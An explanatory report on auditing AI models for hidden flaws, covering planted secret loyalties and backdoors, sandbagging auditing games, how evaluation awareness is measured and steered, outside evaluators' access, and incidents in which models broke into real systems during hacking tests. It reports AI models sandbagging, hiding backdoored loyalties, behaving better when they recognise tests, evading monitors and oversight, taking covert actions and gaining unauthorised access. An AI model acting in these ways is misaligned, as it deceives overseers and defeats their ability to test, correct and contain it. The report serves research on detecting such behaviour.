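Petri's conversations were more flexible, but they did not reveal the loyalty either until the tester knew who the politician was. Even a tester with full information needed to compare the results with those from an untrained model. With that information, Petri drew out loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the trained models, but it also drew similar-looking replies in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest untrained model, since weak models may go along with an extreme request on anyone's behalf.

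A tester could in theory try every combination of politician and condition. Testing 100 politicians under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be among the 20.

Each technique produced only 30 replies per model at each level of knowledge, and 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent. The combined result is much stronger, but it rests on a limited set of prompts. Lamerton and Roger did not try any white-box tools, so their experiment provides no evidence that inspection would have succeeded where black-box testing failed. They think such tools might work, because simple classifiers trained on activations have detected an earlier kind of backdoor.

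They did test contextual access, and it helped. They mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones, took samples of 100 and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each conversation was from 1 to 5. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned set. At 6.25 per cent, 3 of the 5 top-rated conversations did, and at 3.125 per cent, 1 of the 3 did. The models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations.

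One flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, so this method is promising for small datasets, but false alarms would make it harder to use on large ones. In each sample, two of the 90 or so ordinary conversations also received the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. If those 250 were among ten million documents, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate would flag 200,000 harmless ones. An attacker may also be able to write training examples that look innocent individually.

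The loyalty took about 60,000 examples to plant, whereas a model in a comparison run learned to respond to a fixed phrase after fewer than 900. A complicated hidden behaviour may therefore leave more evidence in the training data than a simple trigger like the furniture shop's odd phrase.

### How closely do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Auditing games are useful only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as ones that arise naturally. The usual worry is that planting a behaviour leaves obvious traces. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their Taboo models on little except the secret word, which made it unrealistically easy for white-box tools to find. When they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation, the white-box tools' advantage largely disappeared.

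Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way a behaviour is planted in a model affects how easily tools find it. ("Model organism" is the usual term for a model with a planted behaviour.) They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that versions with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then be due mainly to the training method.

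Activation oracles identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 11 per cent when the examples were part of the model's normal later training, which is closer to how an accidental flaw might arise. When a second model learned the quirk by imitating the first, the average was 16 per cent. Unlike in the Taboo case, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. The strongest results generally came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk, which a tester of a new commercial model may not have.

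These models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. But the study is a good reason to distrust any ranking of tools based on models trained in only one way. AuditBench, which used four combinations of training methods, had already shown that the ranking can change between them.

Artificial training can also make inspection look less effective than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that many of the *Pando* models had become noticeably worse at conversation and reasoned in an unnatural style. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens's results improved most on the models that regained the most general ability, so damage to the models may partly explain its poor results in *Pando*.

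Wang and colleagues then planted biases, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients, in a model that answered medical questions. All three white-box tools they tried helped uncover the racial bias, but one of them, steering, made a bias about age harder to find. Black-box testing did best on models where the bias appeared in the step-by-step reasoning, which testers could read without any special tool.

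A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of suitable cases and clearly more often than the original model. The paper's own method, a restricted form of fine-tuning, worked on all seven. Some failures on such models could therefore have occurred because the behaviour was barely present. This matters less for the main AuditBench results, which came from 70-billion-parameter models that all displayed their behaviour more than the version not trained to show it.

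Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools that succeed in auditing games failed on the naturally occurring behaviours they studied. A planted secret often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as the idea of gold in a conversation that has nothing to do with gold, which gives the investigator a strong clue. Ordinary parts of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", usually caused the natural behaviours. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Among the prompt changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output made the link explicit in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

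By this reasoning, inspection should be most useful for flaws planted deliberately, such as a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and less useful for bad habits that arose from ordinary training. That is plausible, but the Lottery results suggest that a careful attacker could plant a behaviour that is hard to read from the model's internals.

Some auditing games are easy by design. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models, which provide a check on false alarms that AuditBench lacks. The result is reassuring about crude sabotage, but it is not evidence about a model that conceals what it is doing.

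Developers have also used inspection on faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Some prompts in that data had been translated into English, but their replies were still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed this and three other published cases, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved time by pointing to one guess among many, which the researchers could then confirm by looking at the data.

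Another of Anthropic's examples is harder to check, because there is no dataset or planted answer to compare the tool's descriptions against. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, those descriptions indicated that the model was internally considering how to avoid detection. A tester who saw only the model's replies might never have suspected this, and testers would most want to rely on the tool in such cases.

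## Can tests be trusted when a model behaves differently under test?

Most of the methods described so far assume that a model performs as well in a test as it would elsewhere, and treats testers much like other users. But a model may sandbag, which means deliberately hiding an ability, or recognise the test and behave better than it would with real users. The furniture shop's agent might write clumsy fraudulent emails for a tester but convincing ones for a thief. It might also refuse a suspicious refund only when the customer's name looks invented, which suggests a test.

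### Five models, two of them sandbagging

The UK's AI Security Institute organised a game to find out whether skilled people can catch a model that is sandbagging, or hiding its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tasks.

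Two of the models did worse on certain tasks unless the input contained a password. The red team used the password to prove that the ability was still there. Under the rules, adding the password had to raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The other three models did not underperform in this way, but the red team had given two of them odd, harmless behaviors to try to cause false alarms.

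In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. For comparison, the team also had a small model it knew was honest. The table gives the team's overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

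| Model | What it was | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, and weaker than it looked | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The probabilities of sandbagging that the team reported don't quite match what it believed, because it could win only by giving at least 90 per cent for each sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for each honest model. Taylor and colleagues think this led it to exaggerate.

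After 240 person-hours of skilled work, the team did not do clearly better than guessing, though five models are too few to show that it did worse. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19 per cent of the time, and at most two right half the time.

A low score is suspicious only if the tester has good reason to expect a higher one. Yew was a copy of the small honest model the team was using for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that size, so it read ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of deliberate failure.

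### What each method contributed

In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, because the model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. The AI agents helping to read the transcripts also overinterpreted honest errors. When Baobab scored 49.9 per cent on a science test, one agent suggested that it was aiming for a score that was neither suspiciously low nor high.

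Prompting did more harm than good. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Cedar improved less than the honest Yew. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. One prompt did succeed, raising Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points, but there were also many false alarms.

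In the first phase, the team's white-box evidence came from probes. The team recorded each model's activations while it played an honest or a dishonest character, and trained the probes to tell the two apart. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, which was probably the best evidence anyone had at that stage. The team didn't rely on these scores because it could not confirm what the probes had learned, and it could see that harmless habits were triggering them in Baobab and Oak.

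Taylor and colleagues think that trusting the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. The team's caution was still reasonable, since probes never worked on Oak. When the team told Oak to underperform, its deception scores did not rise. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later research in which probes also worked better on some models than on others and transferred poorly between types of deception.

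Fine-tuning worked best. For each task, the team took one transcript of a Claude Opus model solving a problem that was hard for the suspect model, and trained the suspect model on it many times. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time before it could train on any task that involved tools, but Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points.

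Oak shows how easily a model that sandbags narrowly can escape detection. Training Cedar on science questions also raised its scores on other tasks, including the hacking puzzles, but training Oak on reasoning or programming questions did not improve its hacking, so the team became less suspicious of it. A tester who doesn't know which ability a model is hiding has to repeat the training for every ability that matters.

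Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and so did the comparison model on a reasoning test. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning game. The team also kept whichever stage of the training gave the largest gain, which would tend to inflate every model's measured improvement.

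None of the methods that Taylor and colleagues tried after the game clearly separated the two groups. One was to add random noise to the weights, which might disrupt the sandbagging before it damaged the underlying ability. At the best noise level, accuracy on tasks where a model was sandbagging rose by an average factor of 1.09, compared with 1.04 on tasks where it was not.

### Is removing sandbagging enough?

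Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models on the task it came from. A developer that only needs to know how dangerous a model could be can train every model this way and use the higher score, whether the model had been hiding an ability or had just not yet performed at its best.

Detection proved harder because it requires telling these two cases apart. The size of the gain is not enough to distinguish them, since Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. Yet a developer may badly need to know which case it has. If a careless training method caused the underperformance, removing it solves the problem, but if the model was protecting some aim of its own, its behaviour on other tasks is also in doubt.

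Even removing sandbagging may be harder outside the game. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a reason to hide an ability might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then still sandbag elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct demonstrations to train on. Developers could instead reward good answers when they occur, but this fails if the model never gives one. Both sandbaggers in the game also came from the same original model.

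In another respect, the game may have been harder than reality, because the red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that underperformed because of their prompts. In 2,402 of 2,419 samples, the model reasoned openly about being tested, and replacing that reasoning with ordinary reasoning restored the correct answer. A tester with grey-box access could have caught those models by reading their reasoning.

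Checking a model's reasoning for signs that it is behaving differently under test may not work for much longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. This shows what Astra can do under pressure, not what it does without it, but a reasoning trace with nothing incriminating in it is now weaker evidence than it was.

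### How can testers tell that a model has recognised a test?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between a model recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Testers have four ways to check whether a model recognises a test, and each misses different cases.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". This grey-box evidence gives a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks from leading models, but the researchers could see only part of the reasoning for most of those models.

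Testers can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, which needs only black-box access. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to 12 models and asked which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of three major developers scored higher than its predecessors.

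The sample probably inflates these scores somewhat. About 76 per cent of the test transcripts were chats rather than agent tasks, compared with 56 per cent of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test would score 0.60. The real transcripts also seemed more or less realistic depending on which model had written the replies. In one comparison, all the judges, including those from rival companies, rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic.

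Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They assume that the model answers honestly, but did not test this. A model that sandbags on other tests could also hide its ability to recognise them.

Probes can be used to detect evaluation awareness from a model's activations. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) averaged Llama-3.3-70B's activations in testing contexts, subtracted the average for deployment contexts, and used the difference as the direction for "test". Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a random direction and 0.58 for a rule based on prompt length. They used the same data to choose the best of 80 layers and to score the probe, so 0.82 is probably slightly too high.

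A high score from the probe may mean only that the text looks like an exam, not that the model represents its answer as one nobody will act on. The probe classified between 37 and 100 per cent of the prompts in four sets of deception tests as test-like, but it also reacted to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark questions.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that the signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that in larger models the cues come less from a prompt's format and more from its context. A probe that works on a small model may therefore track something else in a large one.

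### Stated and unstated awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

The fourth method uses a second model to describe activations in words, as natural language autoencoders do. Anthropic applied such a tool to Claude Mythos Preview during automated behavioural audits, excluding conversations that openly mentioned evaluation. The tool described the activations from just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write.

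In 83.0 per cent of turns, neither the descriptions nor the model's own text showed any sign of awareness of being tested. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 7.6 per cent showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, divides this last group into turns with only unstated awareness (6.5 per cent of all turns), only stated awareness (0.8 per cent) and both (0.3 per cent).

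Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) is a policy article from a company that tests models for deception. It compares the 6.5 per cent of turns in which only the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested with the 0.8 per cent in which only the model's own statements did. A fairer comparison includes the turns with both. Counted this way, the descriptions indicated awareness in 6.8 per cent of turns and the model stated it in 1.1 per cent, so white-box access still revealed awareness in about six times as many turns.

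In the same breakdown, the descriptions clearly indicated awareness in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model said it was being tested. Either the tool misses many cases, or the model sometimes reached the conclusion while writing, after Anthropic took the reading. The 6.8 per cent figure could therefore be too low. It could also be too high if the describing model tends to label anything strange as a test.

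Anthropic checked for false alarms with 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed unstated awareness, and none showed stated awareness. This is a good result, but programming is much less dramatic than the audit scenarios, and Anthropic accepts that higher-stakes real conversations might produce more false alarms. It also built a probe, but the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

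Such cases can be hard to interpret. In one, Anthropic gave the model the role of shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, where a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, while the descriptions referred to the exchange as a safety evaluation. Nearly any informed reader would also think it was a test. If a real request of this kind looked just as much like a test, the model would presumably refuse it too.

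### Does recognition change what a model does?

Testers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering that recognition. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted covert actions, such as withholding information that it should have reported. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such reasoning.

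The starting rates differ, presumably because one experiment began with conversations in which o3 had mentioned a test and the other with conversations in which it had not. Removing mentions of a test closed almost the whole gap, while inserting them closed only about half. An inserted sentence may be less convincing to the model than a conclusion it has reached itself. Because both edits moved behaviour in the expected direction, they probably did not change it merely by damaging the reasoning.

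Other models react less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But according to a summary by Bharadwaj, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Goodfire found that such statements make newer open-weight models look safer than they are.

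The results may conflict partly because "awareness" includes different kinds of reasoning. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning such as "the user is testing my boundaries". In the open model Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests from a safety benchmark was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind. An experiment that removed both kinds at once could find little change even if each had a strong effect.

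A model can also still recognize a test after mentions of it are edited out of its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller replication with another model the gap was 65 points. So even if editing the reasoning changes a model's behavior only slightly, recognizing the test may still have a large effect.

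### What steering adds

Steering is meant to address cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning. The tester subtracts a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations and repeats the audit. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a clear demonstration in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave in the test as it did with real users.

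Anthropic subtracted three directions from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview, representing being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. It subtracted them about as strongly as it could without garbling the output. Subtracting each one reduced the model's stated awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Subtracting random directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect.

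Anthropic had found similar changes in earlier models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing features for "fake or suspicious content" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced stated awareness and increased misbehaviour. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in a discussion on Ivanov's page, reports moderate increases in misbehaviour from one direction and much smaller ones from the rest.

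These results are not enough to conclude that the models had been behaving well because they knew they were being watched. The largest increase in Mythos Preview was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it, which reduced suspicion could also explain. A direction derived from agents that realise they are being tested may also capture ordinary suspicion, and a less suspicious model would be easier for a criminal to fool in real use as well. The comparison with random directions rules out general damage to the model, but not this side effect.

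A better control would be to apply the same steering to realistic conversations that the model does not take for tests. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, the steering would be making the model less cautious rather than less aware of being tested. Suspicion of the user would explain the increases in deception less well, but those increases were small. Even with steering, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6.

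Steering may also do too little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that its effect on stated awareness varied widely between models, and that strong steering broke their output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested steering on a model that produces a particular marker when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering had less effect.

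The evidence supports several kinds of access, and only some of it concerns activations. Editing a model's reasoning, as Apollo Research did with o3, requires a way to insert text into the reasoning but not access to the weights. That work on o3 is also the strongest evidence that recognising a test changes a commercial model's behaviour. The strongest evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so comes from Mythos Preview, though Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on the scenarios that produced the most unstated awareness.

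### The newest models

Recent improvements in test results are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, and that it is significantly more likely than earlier models to state that it is being tested. Its behaviour may really have improved, but its scores could also be higher because it recognises more tests and behaves better in them.

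The same question applies to OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. The company gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's system card lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.

Astra's score of zero does not establish how it behaves in general. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that OpenAI conceded in its launch material, published on 3 September, that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight. Rerunning the test with the reasoning edited, or with a scenario taken from real work, would show how much of the fall from 48 per cent depends on Astra recognising that it is being tested.

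*A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Apollo Research uses findings like this to argue for deeper access to models.

### Could testers make the test look real instead?

A black-box tester can also try to remove any signs that the model is being tested. Unlike steering, this doesn't require the tester to know how the model represents a test. It also leaves the model unaltered, so the result can't be a side effect of changing the model.

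Some changes that make a test harder for a model to recognize take little effort. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own situation eliminated awareness even in capable models. A tester could spend weeks inventing convincing colleagues and emails for a fictional company, and the model could still recognize the test because the task is one that nobody would assign.

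Telling the model that it is not in a test is even easier, but probably won't keep working, because a model may learn that such statements come from testers rather than real customers. In the marker experiment, a line saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect than a line saying that it was not being evaluated.

Tests built from real material are more promising. In the deployment simulations described earlier, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model continue real users' old conversations. Anthropic's check of its own coding transcripts also suggests that models seldom mistake ordinary work for a test. However, continuing an old conversation does not perfectly match real use. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with text from the model under test, and the judges' ratings still varied with which model had written the original.

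The furniture shop could replay last month's correspondence, with the names changed, through a test copy of its agent and compare the copy's decisions with the live agent's decisions on similar customer requests. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody knew whether the copy had recognised the replay. The comparison requires contextual access to records of real use, but not white-box access.

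Tests are hardest to make realistic in the situations that matter most. Mythos Preview showed particularly high rates of unstated awareness of being tested when it faced shutdown, had great freedom in a high-stakes situation, or came across evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. Old conversations contain few such situations, and invented ones tend to look artificial. White-box tools can help without steering the model. A developer could write 20 versions of a shutdown scenario, use activation descriptions to find the ones the model seems to treat as real, and give those to black-box testers. This would work only if the tools could tell the versions apart, and testers would need new scenarios if developers later trained their models on these.

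## What access do outside testers of frontier models get, and what would more cost?

Until recently, outside testers of an unreleased model typically had a few days to query it through an API before launch. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In the sandbagging game described earlier, a skilled team with about 240 person-hours, equal to six people working full-time for a week, did not clearly do better than guessing. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build the software that lets a model use tools, or rerun failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks and familiar prompts, which mostly reveal obvious flaws.

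Testers have also had to take some things on trust. In one case, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement is useful, but it comes from the company under examination.

Some outside testers have had access to more than the finished model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, OpenAI stated that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR greater access. Each company let METR test its most capable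 internal model, read the model's raw reasoning and see other non-public information, but METR could disclose only what the companies approved.

### Testers inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team in October. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

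OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This fits the principles OpenAI set out in September, which include time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The fullest accounts of the individual agreements are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the long quotations in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

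| Assessor at OpenAI | Scale | What it may inspect | Terms particular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems; conversations with researchers | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees said, unless it can establish the point independently |
| METR | In the first phase, OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
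| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many old transcripts, safety documents | May not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish some findings |

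Of these descriptions, only Goodfire's centres on a model's internals. The other three assessors get mostly grey-box and contextual access, in the form of reasoning, records and documents. OpenAI may grant more as the work proceeds. Transluce can request more access and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. It plans to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the details.

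The rule on conversations with employees could keep Apollo Research from publishing an important fact. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a week. If no log records this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research cannot publish it. It can publish that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but not whether it was serious.

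### What fuller information changed

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports give some idea of what outsiders learn from documents that the public cannot see. In October 2026 three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

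After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though this did not reverse the overall conclusion. The review was relatively lightweight, relied only on reading the internal version of the report, and began before METR's staff had their employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

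Fuller information has also moved METR in the company's favour. METR's May 2026 review assessed Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate AI research. METR would probably have disagreed with the argument based on Anthropic's report alone, but additional evidence changed its judgement. Secrecy therefore does not always protect a developer's reputation, because evidence left out of a report can strengthen the developer's case, as it did here.

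Some of the useful evidence was public. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR mainly questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise them as tests and partly because they had missed some minor misaligned behaviour. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, a record that is not available to someone testing a model before its release.

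In November METR published the results of an assessment with much deeper access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its researchers remained very uncertain even after seeing the evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

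It is not certain that the documents caused METR's staff to change their minds, because no second team assessed the same models with less information. But fuller access did more than confirm what companies had published, which suggests it is worth the effort. It also did not always make the companies look worse, so there is less reason to suspect the reviewers of hunting for faults.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August that the search had missed a set of transcripts, while they were assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.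 Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### Why the date of a test matters

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without human direction, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testing the finished model could not have prevented either incident, because the harm occurred before that testing could take place.

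Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) builds a general argument on the Hugging Face case. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and a misaligned model could use that time to run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt its successor's training. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better in it. A tester who arrives in the last week before release with full white-box access could do something about test recognition, but little about earlier internal use or gaps in the company's monitoring and response.

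Apollo Research has also set out when checks during training would find something that a check at the end would miss. In its analysis, a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues its own aims, escapes detection only if it can both act covertly with enough skill and hide its reasoning. If it lacks either ability, testers can find good evidence of scheming. For example, if a model acquired a hidden aim a third of the way through training, learned to act covertly by the halfway point, and learned to disguise its reasoning only near the end, testers could catch it for more than half of the training run, but not afterwards. If it acquired the aim last, after both abilities, earlier checks would find nothing.

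The strength of the argument depends on the order in which these traits appear, which nobody yet knows for real models. Apollo Research accepts that scheming might be undetectable throughout training, in which case testing earlier would not help. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, because it is becoming the kind of embedded evaluator it argues for. But its first point does not depend on scheming, because a company that runs an unreleased model on its own systems is already exposed to whatever that model does.

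The recent incidents also show a danger in testing models earlier. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released models, as is normal in such tests. More tests of unfinished models would create more chances for this kind of accident unless testers also check that the models are contained.

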